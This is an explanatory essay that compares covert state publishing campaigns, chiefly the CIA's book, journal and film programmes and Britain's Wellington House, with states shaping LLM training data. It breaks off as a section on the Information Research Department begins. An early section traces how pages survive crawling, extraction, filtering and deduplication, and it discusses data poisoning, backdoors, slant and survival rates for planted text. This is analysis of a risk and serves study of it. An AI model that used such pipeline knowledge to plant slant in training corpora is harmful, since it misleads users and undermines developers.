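# Covert state publishing campaigns as a precedent for manipulating AI training data

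## What is being compared: covert publishing campaigns and web-scale training data

During the twentieth century, several governments secretly paid for, commissioned or steered books, magazines, films and broadcasts, which then reached the public under other names. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) alone produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books before the end of 1967, according to a 1976 US Senate committee report. Many people now get information from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These computer systems learn to write from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. Could states use the same covert methods to shape what these models learn?

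### Covert sponsorship and the colours of propaganda

Covert sponsorship means state funding or direction of a publication that the state hides from readers, and sometimes from the author too. Here "covert" has the narrow sense given in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Glossary Department of Defense Military and Associated Terms* (1987), where a covert operation conceals its sponsor, while a clandestine one conceals the operation itself. A covertly sponsored book is therefore published openly, with a title page, a publisher and perhaps reviews, and its sponsor wants people to read it. This openness makes a comparison with training data possible, since software can copy a text that anyone can read online.

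Jowett and O'Donnell, in *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*, define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in a way that serves the propagandist. Nothing in that definition requires the message to be false. Writers on the subject commonly sort propaganda by colour, according to how openly the sponsor appears:

- White propaganda states its source. American Foreign Relations' *Propaganda* gives the example of the Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster.
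- Grey propaganda leaves its source unclear. In the 1960s the CIA financed and controlled Radio Free Europe while publicly denying any connection, and appeals on American television asked viewers to support the station with "truth dollars".
- Black propaganda falsifies its source. During the Second World War the New English Broadcasting Station presented itself as the work of discontented British subjects. Germany ran it.

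Sources apply this scheme differently. Jowett and O'Donnell consider both the honesty of the label and the accuracy of the content, so on their account the Voice of America became grey in 1961, when it denied American involvement in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, although it broadcast under its own name throughout. The glossary in the U.S. Senate report classifies by source alone. Usage has also changed over time. Lighter (2024), in *gray propaganda*, quotes a 1951 *New York Times* article that classed both concealing a source and falsifying it as black. Sorting by source is more useful here because sponsorship and accuracy vary independently. On that basis, a secretly subsidised book by a real author is grey even if everything in it is true, while a book written by intelligence officers and attributed to an invented author is black.

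### From web page to trained model

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a body of writing called the training corpus, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

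Outsiders often cannot check how a given page gets into a corpus. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, makers of proprietary models usually share basic facts such as the size of the corpus and its main sources. Makers of "open-weight" models release the model but not necessarily its training data. A few projects release everything, including Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data preparation in enough detail to follow a page through it. Commercial developers may prepare their data differently.

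The page first has to enter a web crawl, an automated copy of a large part of the public web. The main open crawl, Common Crawl, supplied 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, compared with 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Many sites block crawlers, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, and a crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages. According to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Common Crawl allocates this limited capacity mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that many others can reach through few links. This gives an established outlet with many incoming links an advantage, whoever owns it. Ostendorff estimates that each crawl in the study left out tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses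 the crawler already had.

The next step, text extraction, uses software to strip away menus, advertisements and code, and it also loses some material. When Graf and colleagues simulated reader comments carrying planted text, 72% of the comments survived extraction. Advertisements that load through scripts were already missing from the copied page. *CORTEX* (2026) notes that Resiliparse, the extraction tool used for Olmo 3, does not reliably recover details about the page such as its publication date.

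Rule-based filters then discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or are full of symbols or repetition. A language filter follows. About 40% of Common Crawl documents passed the English filter of FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, and *FineWeb2* (2025) built a multilingual corpus from the other 60%. A Serbian page excluded from one model's training data may therefore appear in another's.

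Removing duplicates matters a good deal for propaganda, which works partly by repetition. The Olmo team deleted exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across documents. *CuraWeb* (2026), another web corpus, cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by deleting exact copies alone. After such filtering, an article that a thousand sites reprint word for word may count once. Other pipelines are less strict. FineWeb removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can recur many times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that deduplicating across the whole corpus would halve the number of state-media articles they drew from it.

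A quality filter then scores the remaining text. "Quality" here means predicted usefulness for training, and Ostendorff observes that the usual filters assess only the words on the page, not the site they came from. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text included plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations. Such a score does not distinguish a well-written article by a ministry from an equally well-written one by an independent reporter. Some developers use broader criteria, including factual accuracy and safety in the filter behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), but an accurate but selective article could still score well.

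From the surviving pages, the Olmo team gave science and software more weight than they have on the web, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues report the following counts at different stages of the process.

| Stage in preparing Olmo 3's web text | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklists, rule-based filters and the English filter | 38.8 billion |
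| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Roughly one in eighty of the 252.6 billion documents was kept. Any distinct text had a better chance than that, because many of the documents were repeat captures of the same pages. The odds also depend on the kind of page. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 29% of the extracted pages with planted comments passed the rule-based filters, 40% of those passed the English filter, and 47% of the remainder passed the quality filter, or about one in eighteen overall.

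After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model further on a much smaller, more selective mix. Web pages made up little more than a quarter of the tokens, and synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text made up much of the rest. The last stage, post-training, turns a pretrained model into an assistant through example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. Ordinary web pages have no direct part in this stage. They have already affected the model's weights by then, though post-training can change how readily the model repeats what it learned from them.

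### Text learned in training and text fetched on demand

A page can also reach a chatbot's users through retrieval, which requires no training on the page and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, software looks up documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which can draw on them in its answer. State media can reach users through training or retrieval, as Li and colleagues stress, because it is plentiful and usually free to read.

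Training data is less current than the text a retrieval system can use. Olmo 3 appeared in late 2025 with web text that stopped at the end of 2024, while a retrieval system can return an article published the same morning. The larger difference is that unreliable material is harder to remove from a trained model. An operator can remove a site it considers unreliable from the search index, and later answers will no longer draw on it. Deleting the site's pages from a training corpus does not change a model that has already learned from them, and Graf and colleagues warn that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. For the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, everything before post-training took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised processors.

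A chatbot that repeats a government's claim may have learned it in training, found it through a web search, or both. A tester who leaves the search function on often cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Poisoning, slant and provenance

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might produce nonsense whenever a prompt includes a certain phrase. Poisoning can also create slant, a general tilt in the model's answers on a subject, such as favouring one aircraft maker over its rival however the user words the question. A state that wants to move public opinion would presumably want slant, since ordinary users do not type secret phrases. Evidence about how little text it takes to plant a backdoor does not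 necessarily apply to slant.

Provenance is a record of where a text came from, including who wrote, published, altered and paid for it. A reader of a secretly subsidised book could see who wrote and published it, but not who paid for it. In pretraining, a model may receive a text without any of these three details. An article from a state broadcaster is white propaganda to a visitor who sees the broadcaster's name at the top of the page, but if text extraction removes that name, the same words enter the corpus with their source unclear.

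Deduplication can further obscure where a text came from. Jowett and O'Donnell describe how a propagandist can plant a message in a respectable outlet and then quote it as the outlet's own. Something similar can happen in a corpus without anyone planning it. The Olmo team kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates, so the surviving copy of a state article may be a reprint on someone else's site.

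### Who the state is writing for

A state can affect a model's answers in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, it may write for people, and models pick up the text because it is on the public web, even if the editors never thought about AI. Second, it may write for models on purpose, as some suspect the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, of doing. Such a campaign could look unlike ordinary propaganda because, as Graf and colleagues note, the best sites and wording for reaching crawlers may differ from those that work on human readers. Third, it may regulate the company that builds the model and change the model's answers through law, licensing or pressure, without publishing anything.

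Text that a state writes for people falls outside the definition of data poisoning, because nobody intended to place it in a corpus. Its effect on a model could still be identical, because training software processes the words whatever the motive behind them. Motive matters for other reasons, such as deciding what a government can fairly be accused of and which countermeasures might deter it. Regulation differs from both kinds of text because it acts through a developer who knows about it, whereas a developer who trains on state text may not know about the state's role, just as the buyer of a subsidised book may not. The comparison with covert publishing therefore covers text that states write for people and text that they write for models, but not regulation.

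The historical record could show that states run covert publishing campaigns, how large these campaigns are, how they affect readers, and how outsiders discover them. The corresponding questions for language models are whether states publish text with models in mind, how much state-sponsored text is in training corpora, how much it changes a model's answers, and whether anyone can trace an answer back to a hidden sponsor.

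## The CIA's books, journals and films

Much of what the public knows about the CIA's secret publishing comes from the Church Committee, the US Senate committee led by Frank Church that investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The committee used CIA documents and testimony from current and former officers. The CIA withheld some titles and authors' names, so outsiders cannot check the committee's totals book by book.

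### Secret subsidies for books

In 1961 the chief of the CIA's Covert Action Staff, who was responsible for secret propaganda, explained why the agency valued books. A single book could change a reader's attitude and behaviour more than any other medium could. This did not happen with every book or every reader, the official conceded, but it happened often enough to make books "the most important weapon of strategic (long-range) propaganda". By the same official's account, the CIA could do five things:

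- publish or distribute books abroad without revealing American influence, by secretly subsidising foreign publishers or booksellers
- publish books that an open link to the US government would discredit, especially where the author was in a delicate position
- publish books for operational reasons, whether or not they would sell
- set up and subsidise national or international organisations that publish or distribute books
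- encourage unknown foreign authors to write politically significant books, either by paying them directly or by going through literary agents and publishers

Several of these methods use a manuscript that somebody wrote for their own reasons. The agency decides only whether the book appears, in which languages and how widely.

The committee's total of well over a thousand books includes all those that the CIA produced, subsidised or sponsored before the end of 1967, so a translation that the agency merely paid for counts the same as a book that its officers planned from the start. About a quarter of the books were in English. The total for 1967 alone was well over 200, including books on wildlife and safaris, a Swahili translation of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Russian translations of T. S. Eliot and a parody of Mao's little red book.

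When officers wanted to shape the text, they preferred to deal with the author directly. The chief of the Covert Action Staff wrote that they could then explain their intentions, supply material and check the manuscript at every stage. Paying for the author's time, or advancing money that the author might have to repay, would enforce the arrangement. More often than not, though, the author did not know about the subsidy. Many of the books came from cultural organisations that the CIA backed, and an author who signed a contract with one had no obvious reason to ask who financed it.

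A publisher could also be unaware of the government's interest in a book, as the American publisher of *The Penkovskiy Papers* (1965) was. The book appeared under the name of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and the United States before the Soviet Union executed him. People who knowingly worked for the CIA wrote it, using real material from the case, and a trust fund set up only for this purpose sold the rights to the publisher. The CIA wanted the book published "for operational reasons", but it was also a commercial success.

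Other publishers knew they were working with the CIA. In 1954 a major American house under contract to the agency published a book on the conflict in Indochina, in French and English, and copies went to foreign embassies and selected editors. Another CIA book was about a student from a developing country who had studied in a communist one. Two large American magazines printed condensed versions. Eric Sevareid, a well-known CBS commentator, suggested in a review that American propaganda services could do worse than flood foreign university towns with the book.

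Press exposures between 1964 and 1967 led the CIA to stop publishing inside the United States. Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, ordered that it would under no circumstances publish books, magazines or newspapers there. The agency continued abroad, producing some 250 more books by the time of the committee's report, most of them in foreign languages. Their subjects included commercial law in South Vietnam, the prospects for European union and Chile under Salvador Allende. In 1976 the agency was still using several hundred American academics, who among other tasks occasionally wrote books and other material for use as propaganda overseas.

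### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

A journal can reach the same readers every month under an editor they trust. The CIA's most prominent venture of this kind was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist writers, scholars and artists. It began as a conference in West Berlin in June 1950 and became a permanent organisation based in Paris. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) gives the agency's account. Michael Warner was deputy chief of the CIA's history staff and wrote the book for readers inside the agency, which has since released it with many passages blacked out.

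According to Warner, the officers behind the Congress supported socialists and liberals who opposed Moscow, whom they called the non-communist left. They thought these people could compete with communism's moral appeal in Europe and Asia better than conservatives could. By 1960, according to the later part of the CIA history, the Congress had committees in 19 countries, six major journals and official ties to ten more. Its British journal, *Encounter*, first appeared in October 1953. *Encounter* initially sought readers mainly in Asia, and it soon became one of the leading cultural reviews in English. *Preuves* was its French counterpart.

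The CIA needed a believable public source for its secret funding. At first, its officers sometimes handed over money and said it came from an anonymous donor, but the sums soon grew too large to attribute to one person. The agency then created dummy foundations and also passed money through genuine ones. The Church Committee examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 made by 164 foundations between 1963 and 1966, excluding Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money, as did nearly half of the same foundations' grants for international activities. A 1966 CIA study recommended genuine foundations as the best disguise because they allowed an organisation to convince its own members, as well as hostile critics, that its income was private and respectable.

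The Congress's visible patron was the Farfield Foundation, led by the wealthy Julius Fleischmann, and an editor was unlikely to notice anything inconsistent with private generosity. Irving Kristol, who co-edited *Encounter* in its first years, later recalled that Fleischmann was "very much in evidence, yacht and all", in a letter that the CIA history quotes. The magazine lost about $40,000 a year, which rich trustees could easily have covered. The foundation also supported a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut.

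Rumours of American government money circulated from the beginning. By late 1953, according to a note in Warner's account, people in England took American sponsorship of *Encounter* for granted. Few of those involved tried to find out more. Walter Laqueur, co-editor of the Congress journal *Soviet Survey*, wrote that he had not known and had not tried very hard to learn. Kristol dismissed the rumours, partly because he could not imagine John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, paying for a group of social democrats. Norman Podhoretz, a candidate to succeed Kristol in 1958, thought the idea was a romantic fantasy, and later doubted that he would have refused the job if he had known the truth.

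Some people did know about the subsidy. Melvin Lasky, who got the job instead, later admitted that he had known in 1963, according to the Irish writer and former diplomat Conor Cruise O'Brien in New Left Review. Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division in charge of the Congress, wrote in 1967 that one of *Encounter*'s editors had been an agent. The historian Arthur Schlesinger admitted in a television debate with O'Brien that he had learned of the subsidy while serving in government. He had nevertheless signed a 1966 public letter praising the Congress's independence. The concealment therefore relied on a few people misleading the public and many more preferring not to ask.

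### Books for readers in the Eastern Bloc

*Encounter* had to compete for readers with other magazines, but in the Soviet bloc the obstacle was the censor, so most of the CIA's effort there went into delivery. In *The CIA Book Club*, a review for the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the agency's chief historian, David Robarge (2025), dates the Eastern Bloc book programme from July 1956 to September 1991 and estimates that it delivered as many as 10 million volumes. The programme grew out of clumsy experiments in sending leaflets over the border by balloon and letters to more or less random addresses. Later it worked through front companies and commercial publishers in the United States and Europe, which printed some works themselves but more often supplied copies of existing books.

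Alfred Reisch, who spent 15 years working on the programme, wrote its first detailed history, *Hot Books in the Cold War* (2013). In a review of the book, Leonard Baldyga, a retired officer of the US Information Agency, the government's open information service, describes three methods of delivery. Staff posted books to individuals and institutions, gave them to Eastern Europeans visiting the West, and recruited volunteers to smuggle them in. The programme also paid for conferences and summer schools where guests from the East could help themselves to books, and it supported at least 180 international conferences between June 1962 and September 1965. George Minden, a Romanian-born refugee, oversaw the programme from the early 1960s until it closed. His staff relied on émigrés to choose titles and list recipients. By the mid-1970s, students were the largest group receiving books in person.

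The titles ranged from works by Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, both prominent in American foreign policy, to those of left-wing writers such as Jean-Paul Sartre, Rosa Luxemburg and Herbert Marcuse. Dictionaries and English textbooks were also in demand. Baldyga notes the irony that the Information Agency's officers were sometimes reprimanded for putting left-wing books on their library shelves. The same agency gave many thousands of donated books to Minden's front organisations without knowing that the CIA backed them. A Polish student who received a book by Sartre this way got Sartre's own words, and only the sponsor was concealed.

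The CIA also secretly published a Russian edition of Boris Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*. The Soviet authorities had banned the novel, which follows a doctor and poet through the Russian Revolution. In 1958 British intelligence sent the CIA two rolls of film showing its pages, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. President Eisenhower's Operations Coordinating Board, which oversaw covert activities, gave the CIA exclusive control over how to exploit the novel, provided it kept the American government's role secret. Sarah Pruitt describes what followed in an article for History.com. With help from Dutch intelligence, the CIA arranged a hardback edition in The Hague, and from September 1958 it sent copies to its posts across Western Europe. Most ended up at the World's Fair in Brussels, for which Belgium had issued visas to some 16,000 Soviet visitors. Distributors discreetly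 handed out 355 copies there. The CIA later paid for a miniature paperback, and thousands of copies eventually circulated in the communist countries.

CIA officers saw "great propaganda value" in Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*, according to a file quoted in the BBC's *How the CIA secretly published Dr Zhivago*. They wanted Soviet citizens to wonder what was wrong with a government that would not let them read their greatest living writer in their own language. This argument relied on the ban as much as on the story, so it worked without changes to the text. The CIA has since declassified 99 documents about the edition, and its *Doctor Zhivago* page describes the project as one of many covert publishing programmes.

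### *Animal Farm* and its new ending

The 1954 animated film of *Animal Farm*, by contrast, changed the story. In George Orwell's 1945 satire of the Russian Revolution, farm animals drive out their human owner and then fall under the rule of the pigs. In the last scene, the other animals can no longer tell the pigs from humans. In the film, the animals rise up a second time and overthrow the pigs.

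John Halas and Joy Batchelor, who ran Britain's leading animation company, made the film of *Animal Farm* in London and Stroud. The BFI's *Pig Brother is watching you* describes it as very much a British film, but one that Americans financed and oversaw, with covert money from the CIA. Accounts differ on who had the idea. Times Higher Education credits the American producer Louis de Rochemont. E. Howard Hunt, a CIA officer later notorious for his part in the Watergate burglary, claimed in a 1974 memoir that he started the project. The reviewer in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* suspects Hunt of exaggerating his role but accepts that the operation was real. Leab's *Orwell Subverted* is a full study of the operation, drawing on CIA papers, the Orwell Archive and de Rochemont's documents.

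The Dish's *The CIA and the Screenplay For “Animal Farm”* (2007) quotes the review as saying that the screenwriters revised the script repeatedly, but every version ended with a successful uprising. Leab points out that this ending suited the Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953 and wanted to push communism back, whereas President Truman had tried to contain it. This does not prove that officials dictated the plot, particularly as the project had begun under Truman. However, the historian Tony Shaw found documents showing that the Psychological Strategy Board was involved in making the film. Times Higher Education calls the board an offshoot of the CIA, although Warner describes it as a forerunner of the interagency committees that later approved covert operations.

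At the end of Orwell's *Animal Farm*, the new rulers are as bad as the old ones and the other animals have no way out. The film's message was instead that revolt would succeed, and viewers who had not read the book would naturally have taken that message for Orwell's.

### Fallout

The CIA aimed its propaganda at foreigners. William Colby, its director in the mid-1970s, assured Congress that the agency took particular care not to influence American opinion. The Church Committee examined how often the CIA's material reached Americans anyway, and called the problem "fallout". The term covers any propaganda that reaches people outside its intended audience. In the agency's 1967 order banning publishing in the United States, FitzGerald wrote that fallout from foreign publications was "inevitable and consequently permissible".

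News agencies were one way that stories planted abroad could reach American readers. A former senior official told the committee that nineteenth-century British intelligence could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and feel fairly confident that nobody elsewhere would hear of it. By the 1970s, the official said, nobody could guarantee that the Associated Press would not pick up a hard-hitting article and publish it in the United States. The official thought it would be foolish to give up such a useful technique.

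The committee found an example in the campaign around Chile's 1970 election. The CIA placed stories in many countries, and other outlets then repeated them. A cable summary of 25 September reported good coverage. It listed São Paulo, Buenos Aires, Lima, Mexico City and other cities where this "replay" was continuing, and recorded that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had also carried items. In a separate case file, CIA officers considered whether a cooperative American news executive might print propaganda first, so that Latin American outlets could reprint it from a respected source. The file contains no evidence that the executive agreed.

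The agency also owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. To limit the damage, the CIA privately told a senior official at each of the major American dailies that it controlled the services, which let a few editors treat the material with caution. Readers had no way of knowing, and the committee mentions no similar warning to smaller papers.

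The CIA sometimes intended its books to reach American readers. According to CIA records for 1967, certain books about China circulated mainly in the United States "as a prelude to later distribution abroad". Reviewers often contrasted them with the work of Edgar Snow, an American journalist sympathetic to the new China. In at least one case, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed a CIA book in the *New York Times*. A reader comparing the two would have taken them for independent opinions.

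Hunt, who had handled the agency's contacts with American publishers in the late 1960s, testified that it was impossible to keep such books from Americans. Praeger was a commercial publisher, so people had to be able to see, review and buy its books. Britain could not be the market instead, because the CIA had agreed with the British not to propagandise their people. The agency's project reviewers justified the spending by saying that the ultimate target was foreign, but Hunt thought it highly arguable how much of Praeger's output had any effect abroad.

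Propaganda from secretly funded institutions could also reach the funding country's own citizens. In 1974 and 1975, the CIA gave $170,000 a year towards the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had helped create. South Vietnam's embassy in Washington sent the institution's magazine to American readers, including the office of every senator and representative, while Congress was debating American involvement in the war. According to its records, the CIA had not meant to direct propaganda at the United States.

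Black propaganda hid its source so well that it might deceive the American government, so agency rules required officers to alert CIA analysts and the other intelligence services when a black operation might influence senior US officials or intelligence estimates. The CIA also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau. These safeguards covered only black propaganda and only senior officials. The committee found that Congress and the public had no protection from propaganda of any kind.

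The committee thought fallout did the most harm where readers depended on the sources that carried the propaganda. When few large news organisations could cover an event in a remote place, reports around the world would reflect whatever propaganda dominated the local media. China in the 1960s was hard to visit and little was available to read about it, so readers had few alternatives to a subsidised book by a supposed defector. Scholars who specialised in a closed country might also rely heavily on material that the CIA had paid for. This danger had declined as more Westerners travelled to the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China.

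### Who controlled the content

Once the subsidies became public, defenders of the Congress for Cultural Freedom argued that CIA money had never affected its policy. They could point to real disagreements with Washington. In April 1953 the Congress cabled Eisenhower to ask for clemency for Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were awaiting execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. It later sent the governor of Alabama messages opposing racial segregation. Michael Josselson, the Congress's administrative secretary and the CIA's agent inside it, allowed these statements. He held left-of-centre views himself, and he reasoned that the statements did no harm and earned the Congress a reputation for integrity among the people it wanted to persuade. Criticism of the United States was therefore compatible with the CIA's plan, so it is weaker evidence of the Congress's independence.

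The historian Hugh Wilford, in *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008), emphasises that recipients of CIA money often pursued their own aims. Members of the Congress's American branch, for example, quarrelled in public over Senator Joseph McCarthy, the anti-communist campaigner. In 1954 the branch helped to publish a book against him, when the CIA was anxious to avoid his attention. It also denounced the Paris office for tolerating foreign criticism of the United States. The CIA could not control the branch, but it could stop funding it, and after it did so the branch suspended its activities in January 1957. Many of the agency's own officers distrusted this style of operation because they could not rely on the recipients. Richard Helms, a former director, told the Church Committee that clandestine operators learn not to count on an agent unless they "own him body and soul".

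In *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), Frances Stonor Saunders argues that CIA money brought influence over what appeared in print. One of her examples is a scathing essay about American life by the critic Dwight Macdonald, which *Encounter* turned down in 1958 after the Paris office of the Congress for Cultural Freedom objected. Such interventions seem to have been uncommon, but other contributors can learn from a few refusals what an editor will not accept.

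O'Brien thought that the CIA hardly needed to intervene. If it had picked the editor responsible for politics, that editor could work without any pressure and still produce what the agency wanted. O'Brien's evidence came from a review he wrote in 1963, in which he found that *Encounter* watched closely for oppression in communist countries but said little about it elsewhere. The magazine had published nothing at the time about the sufferings of Cubans under Fulgencio Batista, the dictator whom Fidel Castro overthrew, and O'Brien saw the same silence over Nicaragua, Guatemala, South Vietnam and South Korea. He opposed the magazine's politics and gave no systematic count of its articles, but he did not know of any connection with the CIA when he wrote the review, so such knowledge could not have influenced his judgement.

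O'Brien also explained that writers of the third or fourth rank, who could take a hint, supplied the political articles. First-rank writers, who had no interest in serving any government, unknowingly lent them credibility by appearing beside them.

Warner's history gives this account some support from inside the agency. In 1950 Frank Wisner, who ran the office behind the Berlin conference, refused to fund a permanent Congress unless it removed Lasky, whose job with the American occupation authorities made him too obvious a link to Washington. The agency thus used its money to decide who held a post, although Lasky's exclusion did not last, as he was later appointed at *Encounter*. Warner writes that in the early operations as a whole, no coercion was "involved or necessary", because the office simply made funds available to suitable Americans who already wanted to fight communism. Warner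 adds that a secret subsidy changes an organisation by drawing its interests closer to the sponsor's. The unruly recipients Wilford describes fit this picture too, since those who went too far lost their funding and those who stayed roughly in line kept it.

### Evidence that readers changed their minds

Warner concludes in the CIA history that the Congress's gains outweighed the damage from its exposure. By 1967, Warner argues, few serious observers still believed that Soviet communism had advanced culture, and the Congress deserves some of the credit. Warner also cites its good influence on dissidents behind the Iron Curtain. In a public article, *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50*, Warner (1995) had already written that many people considered the Congress one of the CIA's more daring and effective operations.

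Intellectuals' changes of opinion are weak evidence of the Congress's influence. They had plenty of other reasons to lose faith in Moscow between 1950 and 1967, including the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, and Warner does not try to separate the Congress's influence from these other causes. The internal reports in the history are not much stronger evidence. The claim of "notable success" in drawing intellectuals into the battle against communism appears in an annual request to renew the project's funding, which gave its writers a reason to report success. Laqueur believed that Congress publications circulated secretly in the Soviet Union and were particularly influential in Poland, but he had edited one of them. Warner was not a detached judge either, since he dedicated the book to Josselson's memory.

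Laqueur also suggested that the Congress's seminars and publications would probably have had less freedom under the large private foundations than under the CIA, and Warner finds this persuasive. The later history is at least consistent with it. The Ford Foundation took over the funding in 1966, and the Congress was moribund by the mid-1970s. But the Congress was also recovering from scandal in those years, so its decline is weak evidence of which sponsor was better for it.

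The Eastern Bloc programme left more evidence, because its staff deliberately collected it. Thousands of recipients wrote to the front organisations to thank them, request titles or complain that parcels had gone missing. Even the Military Political Academy in Warsaw wrote to ask where its books were. Reisch's history quotes many of these letters, and Baldyga considers them part of sufficient proof that the programme worked, including that the books influenced readers' political views. The letters show that books arrived and that people wanted them, but they are weak evidence that the books changed minds, since people who asked for Western books were probably well disposed already and those who disliked what they received had little reason to write. Reisch could not obtain Minden's reports for the years after 1974, so the last 17 years are thinly documented. He also had no access to the records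 of the parallel operation in the Soviet Union.

Communist governments behaved as though the books mattered, employing thousands of postal and border officials to intercept them. In December 1976 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent the party leadership a report that blamed Western newspapers and books, among other foreign influences, for bad behaviour by university students. This is good evidence of official fear, although a security chief had an interest in blaming foreigners for discontent. Nobody appears to have compared people who received the books with similar people who did not, so there is no way to separate the programme's effect from everything else that turned Eastern Europeans against their governments.

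## Covert publishing by Britain, the Soviet Union and South Africa

Britain used several of the CIA's methods more than thirty years before the CIA existed. When the First World War began in August 1914, Germany sent posters, leaflets and pamphlets to neutral countries to justify its actions, and British ministers worried most about the effect in the United States. On 5 September the Cabinet decided to respond, according to *Wellington House and British Propaganda during the First World War* (1975), which draws on official records. Charles Masterman, a journalist and Liberal politician, ran the new War Propaganda Bureau, usually called Wellington House after its London offices.

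### Wellington House and its authors

Masterman had already begun recruiting. On 2 September he met twenty-five well-known writers, including Arthur Conan Doyle, H. G. Wells, G. K. Chesterton and Thomas Hardy. Almost all pledged their support, as Jain reports in *The relationship between Ford, Kipling, Conan Doyle, Wells and British propaganda*. On 18 September *The Times* and the *New York Times* both printed an "Authors' Declaration", which argued that Britain could not honourably have stayed out of the war. The signatories described themselves as men and women of divergent political views. They criticised Germany's "official and semi-official" apologists but did not mention that many of the signatories had themselves secretly agreed to write for the government.

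Commercial publishers also helped hide the government's role. Masterman persuaded Thomas Nelson, Oxford University Press, Macmillan and others to publish the bureau's material, according to HistoryNet. Readers of these pamphlets therefore saw a famous author and a reputable publisher, both genuine. According to a post-war official report in Britain's National Archives, quoted by Jain, the government carefully concealed its connection, and apart from official publications, nothing the bureau issued "bore overt marks of its origin".

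By June 1915 the bureau had published 2.5 million copies of books, pamphlets and other material in 17 languages. The total had reached seven million by February 1916, not counting leaflets. These figures come from the bureau's own reports, which 1914-1918-online's *War Propaganda Bureau* (2017) summarises. They count copies printed and don't show how many were read. British consulates helped place pamphlets in libraries, waiting rooms and barbershops. Voluntary societies posted others to their mailing lists.

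In the United States the bureau concentrated on influential people. Sir Gilbert Parker, a best-selling Canadian novelist, headed its American department, which took the names of prominent politicians, academics and industrialists from *Who's Who*. Parker sent them books with a covering letter, presenting himself as a concerned private citizen and hoping they would not consider the gift "an impertinence". His list grew from 13,000 names in 1915 to 160,000 in 1917. He expected the arguments to reach ordinary Americans through book reviews, university lectures and magazine articles, so that they would hear the British case from other Americans. Germany, by contrast, openly sponsored rallies and newspaper advertisements that many Americans resented as interference.

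The novelist Ford Madox Ford, who still used his German surname, Hueffer, wrote two books for the bureau. His friend Masterman asked him to expand articles Ford had already published. In *When Blood Is Their Argument* (1915), Ford claimed there was no such thing as modern German culture. He drew a line on the map from the mouth of the Elbe to a point near Dresden and placed nearly every notable German artist to the south-west of it, with militarist Prussia on the other side. Several literary critics have defended the two books as humane and sincere, partly because the arguments matched Ford's pre-war opinions.

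Jain thinks this defence overlooks what the bureau did with the books. It found publishers for them and posted copies to influential Americans, perhaps without Ford's knowledge. Writers who opposed the war had no such help, and the government could censor or imprison them under wartime law. Even a sincere book could therefore give a false impression of the debate. Ford was also under pressure to prove his loyalty, since the local chief constable had ordered him to leave West Sussex because of his German connections, although the order was later withdrawn.

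Masterman wanted propaganda to rely on accurate information, according to 1914-1918-online's *Propaganda at Home (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2016). The bureau did not always keep to this. In 1915 it translated and distributed the Bryce Report, an official inquiry into German conduct in Belgium. The invasion and occupation led to some 6,700 deaths and the burning of 20,000 buildings, but the report also included refugees' stories of soldiers cutting off children's hands and spitting infants on bayonets. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer stress that no evidence has emerged for the most gruesome of these stories. Conan Doyle and other authors then used the report in their own writing, so readers could find the same unverified stories in both an official document and the work of apparently independent writers.

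A new Department of Information absorbed Wellington House in February 1917 and gave more attention to pictures and film. The public did not learn the full extent of the writers' involvement until 1935.

### The Information Research Department

In January 1948 Clement Attlee's Labour government created another secret propaganda office, the Information Research Department (IRD), this time to counter the Soviet Union. It belonged to the Foreign Office and operated under both Labour and Conservative governments until 1977. Igrek (2020), in *Books as Cultural Diplomacy*, describes its early publishing from the department's own files. Further evidence comes from the later accounts of one of its publishing companies, which journalists obtained for a 1978 *Observer* investigation, *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain* by Fletcher, Brock and Kelly.

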